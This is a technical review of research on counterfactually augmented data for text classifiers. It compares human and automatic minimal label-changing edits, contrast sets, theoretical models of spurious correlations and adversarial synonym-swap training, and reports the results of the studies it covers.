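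High scores on revised texts can overstate what a classifier has learned. The same pool of editors, following the same instructions, wrote both the training and test revisions, so a classifier could benefit from learning how those editors write. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. Tests on texts from other sources avoid this problem. In those tests, with equal amounts of training data, training on the revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews, though several later studies failed to find such gains.

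The editors also disagreed about where to make the minimal edit. When two people revised the same review, the positions that both changed made up only 25.5% of the positions that either changed. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest reviews. There are usually several different small edits that would flip the label of a long review.

### A causal account of why the edits help

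In the SVM trained on original reviews, "horror" was one of the strongest signs of a negative review and "romance" one of the strongest signs of a positive one. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) gives a small mathematical model of how this happens. One feature, $x_1$, determines the label $y$, while another, $x_2$, has no effect on $y$ but shares a hidden cause with $x_1$. In a film review, $x_1$ might be the opinion expressed and $x_2$ the genre.

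If a linear predictor can measure $x_1$ perfectly, it gives $x_2$ no weight. If the measurement is noisy, $x_2$ becomes useful as a second source of information about $x_1$. When the hidden cause and the independent variation in each feature all have variance 1, and every causal effect has strength 1, their formulas reduce to

$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2v}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{v}{3 + 2v}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the weights on the two features and $v$ is the variance of the noise. With no noise the weights are 1 and 0. At $v = 1$ they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at $v = 3$ the irrelevant feature has as much weight as the relevant one. Kaushik and colleagues compare the noise to a neural network's imperfect grasp of meaning after training on a limited number of texts.

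If an editor changes the opinion ($x_1$) and leaves the genre ($x_2$) alone, genre no longer carries information about opinion. Using genre then doesn't improve a predictor's accuracy, even if the predictor measures opinion poorly.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the idea by replacing words in the training data with random ones. An SVM trained on intact reviews scored 87.8% on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. Replacing the words that people had identified as determining the label lowered accuracy by about 11% on IMDb and 28.7% on Yelp. Replacing the other words lowered accuracy by about 10% on IMDb but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp, as their two-feature model predicts. The results for inference fit the model less well. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant words lowered accuracy on other datasets too, by 2.3% to 5.5%, though replacing the relevant ones lowered it far more. Kaushik and colleagues call their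 analysis speculative, and a model with two features can only be a rough guide to text.

### Contrast sets

Label-changing edits can also be used only for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Matt Gardner and colleagues propose that dataset builders slightly edit some of their test examples, usually in ways that change the true label. The texts clustered around one original form a contrast set. They argue that experts should make the edits, because only someone who knows what the dataset should measure can choose revealing changes. They made the edits without using classifiers so that the tests would not be tailored to one model's mistakes.

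The team made contrast sets for ten datasets, and for most of them each edit took one to three minutes. They tested a leading model for each dataset, trained only on the original training data. Besides the ordinary score, they measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every text right, including the original. The table shows results for six of the datasets.

| Dataset and task | Score on originals | Score on edited texts | Consistency |
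|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2, whether a sentence fits two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Model scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points across the ten datasets. To check whether the edited texts were simply harder, team members took the tests themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that others had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and by 1.2, 3.0 and 6.8 points on the other three.

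The consistency figure for IMDb shows that most of BERT's errors were failures to register a changed label. Each IMDb contrast set has one original and one edited review. BERT misclassified 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews, which add up to 22.0%, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. So in nearly every failed pair, it must have got just one review wrong. Since there are only two labels, it gave both reviews in those pairs the same label. Most of these errors were on the edited review, where BERT missed the change.

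The grammar test shows that a high score on an ordinary benchmark can hide such failures. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs with "talks". Replacing that phrase with "with great urgency" makes it belong with "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. It seems to have learned which word usually goes with "with" and largely ignored the words that followed.

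All these results, like those of Kaushik and colleagues, describe models from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones. The method has since been applied to newer systems. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) uses contrast sets to test whether large language models answer multiple-choice questions without using the question. Even a perfect score on a contrast set would not prove that a model's decision boundary is right, since no set of edits covers every text near the original.

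### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Competency Problems* that changing the label with every edit is not best, even if label-changing edits remove misleading correlations. They assume that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should give any information about the label, because negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse the effect of any word. With two labels, each should then apply to half of the texts that contain a given word. They call any detectable departure from half an artifact.

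They model artifacts as the result of biased selection from balanced texts. The collector rejects a text with probability $r$ if it contains a certain word and has the label that doesn't usually go with that word. Suppose 100 texts with the word have the favored label, 100 have the other, and $r$ is 0.5. The collector keeps all 100 texts with the favored label and 50 of the others, so the favored label's share is two thirds. In general, the share is $1/(2-r)$.

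Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the favored label's share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect. With $r = 0.1$, that share is 52.6%, which is indistinguishable from chance in 100 texts but statistically significant at the 5% level in about 1,000. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words with this kind of imbalance in SNLI, including "for" and "to", and classifiers had learned these associations. When they gave an SNLI classifier a single word as input, the words most strongly tied to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the words least tied to it.

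Now suppose that people edit texts from this biased dataset. Let $s$ be the share of edited texts containing the word whose label changed, and $e$ the share in which the edit itself introduced the word. Among the edited texts that contain the word, the favored label's share is

$$p = \frac{1 - r\left(s - es + \tfrac{e}{2}\right)}{2 - r}$$

This equals one half in three cases: $r = 0$, $e = 1$ or $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$. If $r = 0$, the data had no bias before editing. If $e = 1$ for every word, the edits left no original word in place. That leaves $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so editors should change the label about half the time.

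For example, suppose 900 reviews contain "horror", 600 negative and 300 positive. This is the bias that $r = 0.5$ produces. Editors revise each review once and always keep the word, so $e = 0$.

| Edits that change the label | Edited reviews, negative / positive | Negative share, edited only | Negative share, edited and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 / 300 | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 450 / 450 | 50% | 58% |
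| All | 300 / 600 | 33% | 50% |

Changing every label reverses the correlation in the edited reviews, and changing half removes it. Gardner and colleagues prove their result only for the edited texts, whereas the training sets of Kaushik and colleagues combine each original with its revision. In these combined sets, the correlation disappears only if every edit changes the label (last column). The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different datasets.

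Neither works for the words that editors use to change the label. When Kaushik's editors turned negative reviews positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good" and "best", and "great" and "good" were also among the words they removed most often when turning positive reviews negative. Edits like these strengthen the correlation between "great" and praise. The formula assumes that the choice of words to edit is independent of whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues concede that no human editor can meet this condition, and they offer one half as a guideline.

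Results from two existing contrast sets also fit the theory. For BoolQ, the median word had an $s$ of 0.43, and almost all the word correlations in the edited questions were within the range of chance. For IMDb, where every edit changed the label, the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Two datasets can't rule out other explanations, though.

### Whether every word correlation is a fault

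Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the theory treats different kinds of correlation alike. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both tend to appear in positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A classifier should ignore the correlation for "pizza", but the one for "amazing" reflects the word's meaning. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, making every word uninformative would require negated phrases such as "wasn't great" to be exactly as common as plain ones, which is unlikely in any real collection of text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise argues that many correlated words affect the label, so a classifier shouldn't ignore them.

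Eisenstein concludes that distinguishing harmful correlations from useful ones requires knowledge of the task. This objection does little to weaken the case for minimal label-changing edits, because an editor uses that knowledge when choosing which words to change. But it is a reason not to judge the edited data by whether every word is balanced across the labels.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) raise a more troublesome problem in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Their training set consists of "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Every word appears once with each label, so the set is perfectly balanced. A classifier can still get all four phrases right by memorizing the word pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

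These phrases are also minimal label-changing edits of one another, since changing one word turns "very good" into "very bad" or "not good" and flips the label each time. So minimal pairs can keep a classifier from relying on a single word but still let it learn a bad rule based on two words. Balancing pairs of words as well would block that rule, but Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination of words leaves nothing to learn.

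*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word sequences most strongly tied to a label in natural language inference data. A language model then rewrites the premises of examples containing these sequences so that a conflicting label applies. The aim is to bring each label's probability given the sequence to about 0.5.

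### Producing the edits automatically

Human editing is slow and expensive. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on two small datasets. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) covers 66 studies of methods for producing counterfactual texts. Two earlier systems, MiCE and CREST, hide part of a text and use a language model to fill the gaps to suit a different label. Newer methods such as iFlip use a large language model to rewrite the text.

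To prepare MiCE, Ross and colleagues use the classifier's gradients to find the words in each training text that most affect its prediction. They hide those words and train T5, a language model, to restore them from the rest of the text and its label. To make an edit, they hide influential words again but give T5 the opposite label, so it fills the gaps with words that suit that label.

MiCE then searches for the smallest share of the text it can hide and still flip the prediction. It tries four shares between 0 and 55%, raising or lowering the share depending on whether the last one worked, and generates 15 versions at each. If none flips the prediction, it keeps the three most promising versions and edits them further, for up to three rounds. It stops when the classifier under study predicts the new label.

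MiCE's only check on the label is whether the classifier's prediction changes, so it can return either an edit that changes the true label or one that merely fools the classifier. In one example, a reviewer praises a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and gives it 7/10. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10 and left the praise alone, and the prediction went from positive to negative. This edit is valuable as an explanation because it suggests that the classifier relies on the number. But Ross and colleagues warn that naively training on such edits could reinforce a model's biases.

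On 76 reviews from the IMDb contrast set, MiCE's edits were similar in size to those of human editors, changing 17.9% of the text on average compared with 14.9%. But MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that people changed. Human editors often disagree with one another too, so this alone doesn't show that MiCE's edits were wrong.

In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) replace the gradients and the search with a trained selector. They first train a model to classify texts from a limited share of their words, such as 30%, which forces it to pick out the most informative ones. CREST hides the selected words, and T5 fills the gaps to suit the new label. To evaluate the edits, they checked whether a separate classifier assigned the intended label and measured how much of the text had changed.

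| Source of edits | Agreement, film reviews | Size of edit, film reviews | Agreement, inference | Size of edit, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | 93.4% | 0.14 | 93.9% | 0.42 |
| MiCE with its search | 72.1% | 0.20 | 76.2% | 0.35 |
| CREST, 30% hidden | 75.8% | 0.33 | 75.5% | 0.29 |
| CREST, 50% hidden | 93.2% | 0.66 | 81.2% | 0.41 |

On film reviews, CREST matched the human editors' agreement rate only with edits more than four times as large. At that size the argument from minimal pairs no longer applies, because almost any part of the text could explain the new label. An easier remedy is to discard edits that CREST's own classifier does not assign the intended label. With 30% of the words hidden, this raised agreement on film reviews from 75.8% to 86.4%. In a small study, two people rated 50 film reviews and two others rated 50 inference examples. They found human edits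 the most convincing, followed by CREST's and then MiCE's.

Treviso and colleagues also trained on the edits and averaged five runs for each method. Without edits, their sentiment model scored 88.5% on the IMDb contrast set. Adding human edits raised this to 90.4%, and adding CREST's edits raised it to 89.2%. On Yelp reviews, both kinds of edit raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.1%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

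Ordinary training treats an original and its revision as two unrelated texts. Treviso and colleagues also tried using the pairing by penalizing the model when it relies on words in the revised text that the edit didn't change. With this penalty, CREST's edits gave 89.7% on the contrast set and 89.3% on Yelp, again within the variation between runs.

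## The case for varied data over minimal edits

A minimally edited text repeats most of its original, which is already in the training set. A new example takes about as long to train on but adds new words and sentence structures, and perhaps a new way of expressing the label. Sceptics therefore compare a training set of originals and edits with an equally large set of ordinary examples. They also suspect that editors keep making the same few kinds of change, so that a classifier learns those but not the other features that determine the label.

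Kaushik and colleagues found that minimal edits improved results on film reviews when dataset size was held equal. But a few opinion words usually determine a review's sentiment, while in natural language inference the label can depend on who is acting, what they are doing, where, or how many of them there are, and a single edit changes only one of these.

### Equal numbers of edited and ordinary examples

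Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made the comparison for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on three datasets: the 1,700 SNLI pairs that Kaushik's editors had started from (the "seeds"), a set of 8,300 pairs containing the seeds and their revisions, and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested on MNLI, which draws on ten sources of text, whereas SNLI's premises are photo captions.

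The seeds with their revisions gave better results than the seeds alone, but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues then counted the distinct word sequences in each set.

| Length of sequence | 1,700 seeds | 8,300 seeds and revisions | 8,300 ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| Two words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 |
| Three words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 |
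| Four words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 |

The edited set had about 70% as many two- to four-word sequences as the ordinary one, which fits the complaint that edits add little new language. Still, the edited set did about as well on MNLI, so new language can't be the only thing that matters.

On a negation test, RoBERTa did worse after training on the edited set than after training on the seeds alone, whereas elsewhere the edits had only failed to beat ordinary data. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged but can mislead a classifier that associates negation with contradiction.

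Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a likely cause. Contradiction was already the most common label among seeds whose hypothesis contains a negation word, and the revisions made it more common still. Inserting "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction. On the test with the added phrase, their classifier scored 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. On natural MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively. The revisions also strengthened the link between entailment and a hypothesis that reuses most of the premise's words. Yet they made the label much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone, so a set of edits can weaken one shortcut while strengthening another.

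### Whether edits are cheaper

Comparing equal numbers of edited and new examples may be wrong if an edit costs less than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with BoolQ's yes/no questions. They paid people to flip a question's answer by adding or removing up to four words, which turned 4,000 questions into 17,000. Each edited question cost $0.20, and they guessed that writing a new one would cost about $0.60.

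Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit cost $r$. A group of one original and three edits then costs $1 + 3r$, so a budget of $b$ units buys

$$N = \frac{4b}{1 + 3r}$$

questions. A budget of 1,500 buys 1,500 new questions, or 3,000 questions in groups of four if edits cost a third as much. At that price, training on the groups was about 10% more effective on the BoolQ contrast set and 5% more effective on questions from another dataset. The groups kept an advantage up to a cost ratio of about 0.6. When edits cost as much as new questions, the two kinds of data performed about equally on two of the three test sets.

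The relative cost of editing is open to dispute. Joshi and He cite a 2020 study led by Samuel Bowman in which editing an example cost about as much as writing one from scratch. Language models have since made edits much cheaper, but they can also write new examples, so it is unclear how the relative cost has changed. The editors in the BoolQ experiment could also try their questions on a classifier and were asked to continue until they found ones it classified with low confidence, so some of the benefit may have come from choosing difficult questions.

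### What a classifier learns from incomplete edits

Joshi and He offer an explanation for the mixed results. Suppose a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns entailment into contradiction, and so would changing "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, a classifier can fit the pairs using the verbs alone, without learning to check the number.

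Their model makes this precise. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a text consists of robust features $x_r$, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to the label can change in new data:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

Both mean vectors have length 1. A linear model learns to predict $y$ by least squares from unlimited data.

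If editors change every robust feature to a value typical of the other label, the spurious features get zero weight because their effects on training cancel out, as they do for "horror" in a pair of reviews. The result is the ideal classifier, which uses all the robust features and nothing else.

Now suppose editors change only some of the robust features. The others stay the same within each pair while the label flips. This makes them indistinguishable from spurious features in the training data, so they also get zero weight.

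Let $s$ be the squared length of the part of $\mu_r$ that editors change. If they change all of it, $s = 1$. The example with $s = 0.25$ has three features: the verb, which editors change and whose mean is $\pm 0.5$; the number, which they leave alone and whose mean is $\pm 0.87$; and a spurious feature with mean $\pm 1$. The last column gives accuracy on new data in which the spurious feature carries no information.

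| Training data | Weight on verb | Weight on number | Weight on spurious feature | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 76% |
| Originals and complete edits | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 84% |
| Originals and verb edits | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 69% |

Editing only the verb is worse than not editing at all, because the classifier loses its best feature (number) along with the spurious one.

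Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the ideal classifier's score on such new data. Training on originals gives an error of $1/6$, or about 0.17. They state that incomplete edits do worse than this whenever $s$ is below about 0.767. Their proof, however, leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features, which move together because both depend on the label. With that term included, the error is

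$$\frac{1 - s}{2(1 + s)}$$

and the threshold drops to 0.5. At $s = 0.25$ the error is 0.30 (their formula gives 0.45), so incomplete edits do worse than originals on either version. The corrected threshold is also the point at which the accuracies cross.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this narrowing "myopia" and reach a similar result by another route. They measure how closely a classifier's weights point in the same direction as the ideal weights, where 1 is a perfect match:

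$$\cos\theta_{\text{originals}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{|\Phi_s|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2 + |\Phi_u|^2}}}, \qquad \cos\theta_{\text{edits}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{|\Phi_u|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2}}}$$

Here $\Phi_e$, $\Phi_u$ and $\Phi_s$ are the weights on the edited, unedited and spurious features. In the example above, the match is 0.71 for originals and 0.50 for verb edits. The two values are equal when $s$ is one half. Fan and colleagues suggest that edits help more with sentiment than with inference because sentiment depends on fewer features, so one edit covers most of them.

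Whether incomplete edits hurt a classifier also depends on the new data. If the spurious correlation reverses in that data, the classifier trained on originals falls to 50% accuracy, while the one trained on verb edits stays at 69%. A narrow classifier can therefore be safer when such a reversal is likely.

### Training on one kind of edit at a time

Joshi and He sorted the SNLI revisions by type to see whether real classifiers narrow in this way. They trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. For comparison, they trained a separate RoBERTa model on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. In the table, "word swap" means replacing words with others of the same part of speech, and "phrase" means replacing a short phrase.

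| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase | Number word | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

A classifier trained on insertions did well on insertions but scored 67.8% on word swaps, compared with 75.2% for one trained without edits. It also lost 14 points on negation. Training on phrase replacements lowered scores much less, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others.

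Some of these differences come from the particular sample, though. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples, training on word swaps beat training on unedited data on all six types of edit, although in the table it loses on five. The harm from training on insertions persisted but was smaller, with a score of 71.1% on word swaps, against 75.1% for unedited data.

The harm also depended on how much of the training data the edits made up, and narrow edits seem to do the most damage when they make up most of it. When edits were only 10% of 7,000 training examples, the classifier trained with insertions scored 80.4% on word swaps, compared with 79.9% for the one trained without edits. On BoolQ, where edits made up about 7% of the data, training on one type of edit improved accuracy on other types in 10 of 12 comparisons.

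Joshi and He also varied the number of edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. They started with insertions and added one type at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose as the types accumulated. This is the most direct evidence that varied edits help, but it doesn't count against minimal edits themselves, since all the edits were meant to be minimal.

Additional edits introduced too few new kinds of change. On MNLI, edited data outperformed an equal number of ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples, after which the ordinary pairs did better. The advantage also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

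### Making the edits more varied

If edits are too repetitive, editors need better suggestions for what to change. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) searches a large collection of texts for sentences that resemble the original but have a different label. It then gives words from those sentences to GPT-3, a large language model, and asks it to use them in editing the original. For a review that calls a sequel "opaque" and "boring", the search returned a sentence about a "delightful" trailer.

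They added 1,700 texts of various kinds to the full IMDb training set, an increase of about 7%, and trained a classifier on each mixture. The second column gives the word-level edit distance from the original text as a share of the original's length.

| Added texts | Size of edit | Tweets | Film snippets | Yelp | IMDb contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% |
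| Human edits | 0.16 | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| CORE edits | 0.51 | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| Retrieved sentences, not merged into the original | 0.83 | 74.1% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary Amazon reviews | – | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 82.2% |

CORE's edits were three times as large as the human ones, and training on them gave higher accuracy on all three outside datasets, even though roughly 40% of CORE's labels were wrong. The human edits were better only on the contrast set, which consists of small edits. Training on minimal edits thus seems to teach a classifier to handle minimal changes, while training on moderately large and more varied edits carries over better to other text. Training on texts with almost nothing in common with the original gave worse results than CORE's edits on every test set.

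The ordinary reviews made up only 7% of the training data but lowered accuracy on film snippets by 11 points. This effect is surprisingly large, and it is hard to explain if variety is enough. It may be due more to those particular reviews than to ordinary data in general.

The inference results also suggest that repetition is a problem. Without retrieved words to work from, GPT-3 changed negation in 1,400 of its edits, compared with 691 for CORE. Training on those edits lowered accuracy on HANS, the test for reliance on superficial patterns, from 68.2% to 64.4%, while CORE's edits raised it to 72.6%. But when Dixit and colleagues replaced their trained search with simple word matching, HANS accuracy fell to 60.5%. Varied words therefore seem to help only if they lead to relevant changes.

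Variety and minimality also conflict when people do the editing. Dixit and colleagues asked annotators to revise 200 MNLI examples with and without seeing retrieved sentences. Seeing the sentences led to more diverse revisions, but the average edit size rose from 0.48 to 0.77.

A similar gap can arise when edits are supposed to keep the label. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider a classifier that should judge how helpful a product review is, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. An editor reads a cheerful review, assumes the writer is sincere, and produces a gloomy version. If the writer was in fact being sarcastic, they would have written in a neutral tone had they been satisfied, and the classifier never sees that version. Mouli and colleagues prove that always assuming the most likely context can leave such gaps.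 They propose suggesting several plausible contexts to the editor.

### Changing the training instead

Fan and colleagues keep the edits as they are and add two penalties to the training loss. For the first, they treat the originals and the edits as separate environments and push the classifier to rely on features that predict the label in both. A classifier that uses only the edited words does not make full use of the originals, so this penalty should make it use features it had neglected. For the second, they split the classifier's internal representation of a text into a part that affects the prediction and a part that doesn't, and penalise differences between each original and its edit in the part that doesn't.

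With human edits, these penalties raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on outside datasets from 91.6% to 93.0% for sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% for inference. The largest gain, from 81.6% to 87.5%, came with automatically generated sentiment edits. But RoBERTa trained on the original reviews alone scored 90.3%, so the penalties recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training on those edits.

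Fan and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on edited reviews often misclassified complex sentences, such as "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". It labelled this sentence negative, while a classifier trained on originals gave it a 99% probability of being positive. Editors mostly swap words and leave the structure alone, so the classifier may learn to rely on "predictable" and ignore the effect of "but". With the penalties, it labelled the sentence correctly. Fan and colleagues chose five such cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

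In their own equal-size test, edited data generally beat the same amount of unedited data, including for RoBERTa on inference, which contradicts the result from Huang and colleagues. Models trained on edited data scored similarly on MNLI in the two later studies, 71.0% for Fan and colleagues and 70.0% for Joshi and He. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the unedited data, either from which pairs each study drew or from how well it trained its models on them.

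### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests that compared datasets of equal size, minimal label-changing edits clearly helped when examples were very scarce. The early negative results do not contradict this, because they came from sets of several thousand examples.

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the idea in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learned either from $k$ original texts or from $k/2$ originals, each paired with a minimal edit that a language model wrote to flip the label. They kept an edit only if it also flipped the teacher's prediction. They used six datasets, five for sentiment and one for grammar.

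With standard distillation, the pairs raised average accuracy across the six datasets by 7.2 points at $k = 8$ and by 1.9 points at $k = 64$. At $k = 512$ the averages were equal, although accuracy on the grammar task still rose by two points.

Hamman and colleagues attribute the early gains to where the edits fall. In a logistic model, an example's contribution to estimating the weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the two labels. This product is 0.25 at the decision boundary and about 0.02 when the model gives one label a probability of 98%. A minimal flip should land near the boundary, so a few of them can locate it precisely.

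These results carry over only partly to ordinary training. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as the labels, and when Hamman and colleagues removed the probabilities, the pairs' advantage shrank considerably. They also tested on text from the same datasets, but the dispute over inference is about text from other datasets.

*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) extended the method to question answering by having a language model edit a passage so that it supported a different answer to the same question. With 16 to 256 examples, pairs of original and edited passages raised the average score on five datasets from 66.4 to 69.3 for one family of models and from 66.2 to 67.7 for another. On three datasets from other sources, the gains were only 1.2 and 0.7 points.

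Even these gains may overstate the benefit of the edits. The comparison group trained on the $k$ originals about which the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta found that such examples make poor training data for a student. Randomly chosen originals might have narrowed the gap. The finding also complicates the explanation in terms of $p(1-p)$, since originals near the boundary should have been especially informative. Perhaps a student needs to see both sides of the boundary, which takes a pair rather than a single uncertain example.

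Neither study repeats the test by Huang and colleagues, which used thousands of inference examples and text from other sources. The negative result still stands for that setting, although Fan and colleagues disagree with it. The evidence comes from models released in 2019 or earlier.

Other recent work adds edits to the originals without controlling for the size of the training set, so it can't settle the question. Wang and colleagues evaluate iFlip's edits this way. In *Macro* (2026), accuracy on two classification tasks fell by 0.8% and 2.2% with edits taken directly from a language model, but rose on both with edits from a model trained to write better ones. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a rise from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited test pairs but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on the standard test. Like the human edits in the CORE experiment,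 these edits helped most on similarly edited texts.

Minimal edits can also be combined with varied data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* starts with a classifier trained on SNLI and continues training it on about 14,600 originals, their edited versions and an equal number of other SNLI pairs, drawn afresh for each pass. The fresh pairs are meant to keep the classifier from forgetting what it had learned. Consistency on edited pairs rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The classifier had already trained on all of SNLI, so more ordinary pairs alone would probably not have produced that rise. But the same premise-rewriting procedure produced both the training and the test edits, so the test doesn't measure whether the classifier became narrower in other respects.

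## Whether an edit has to fool the classifier

Luu and Inoue's hypothesis also requires every edited text to change the classifier's prediction. One can test this requirement by keeping the kind of edit fixed, such as swapping synonyms, and comparing edits chosen at random with edits found by searching for one that fools the classifier. Ivgi and Berant (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, and also varied whether the search happened once or throughout training.

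### Random edits against searched ones

Ivgi and Berant let an edit replace up to a tenth of a text's words with synonyms from a dictionary. Filters removed any synonym that had a different part of speech, made the sentence much less predictable to a language model, or changed its meaning too much. They used three tasks. SST-2 has single sentences about films, averaging nine words, and IMDb has full reviews. In the third, BoolQ, they edited the paragraph but not the question.

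For the random condition, they added between one and twelve randomly edited copies of each training text, without running the classifier on any of them. For the one-off condition, they trained a classifier, attacked each training text once, and trained a new classifier on the originals and the edited versions. For the continual condition, they reran the attack at every training step against the current classifier, so that fresh edits made up half of each batch.

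They used two attacks, TextFooler and a best-first search of their own. TextFooler never undoes a word swap, whereas best-first search keeps a list of the partial edits it has tried and can return to one. If one swap lowers the true label's probability to 0.60 but further swaps don't lower it, the search can return to another swap that only reached 0.65 and may get from there to 0.40.

The main measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that neither attack can make it mislabel within 2,000 tries. The table gives training times as multiples of ordinary training time.

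| Edits used in training | SST-2 | IMDb | BoolQ | Time (SST-2 / IMDb / BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| 1 random edit per text | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.9 / 1.5 / 2.1 |
| 8 random edits per text | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 5.4 / 8.0 / 9.3 |
| 12 random edits per text | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 6.3 / 11.5 / 13.2 |
| TextFooler, once | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 3.0 / 56.1 / 8.6 |
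| Best-first search, once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 5.4 / 60.0 / 63.2 |
| TextFooler, continual | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 3.9 / 58.0 / 28.1 |
| Worst of 1,000 random edits, continual | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 14.8 / 249 / 280 |
| Best-first search, continual | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 21.1 / 271 / 216 |

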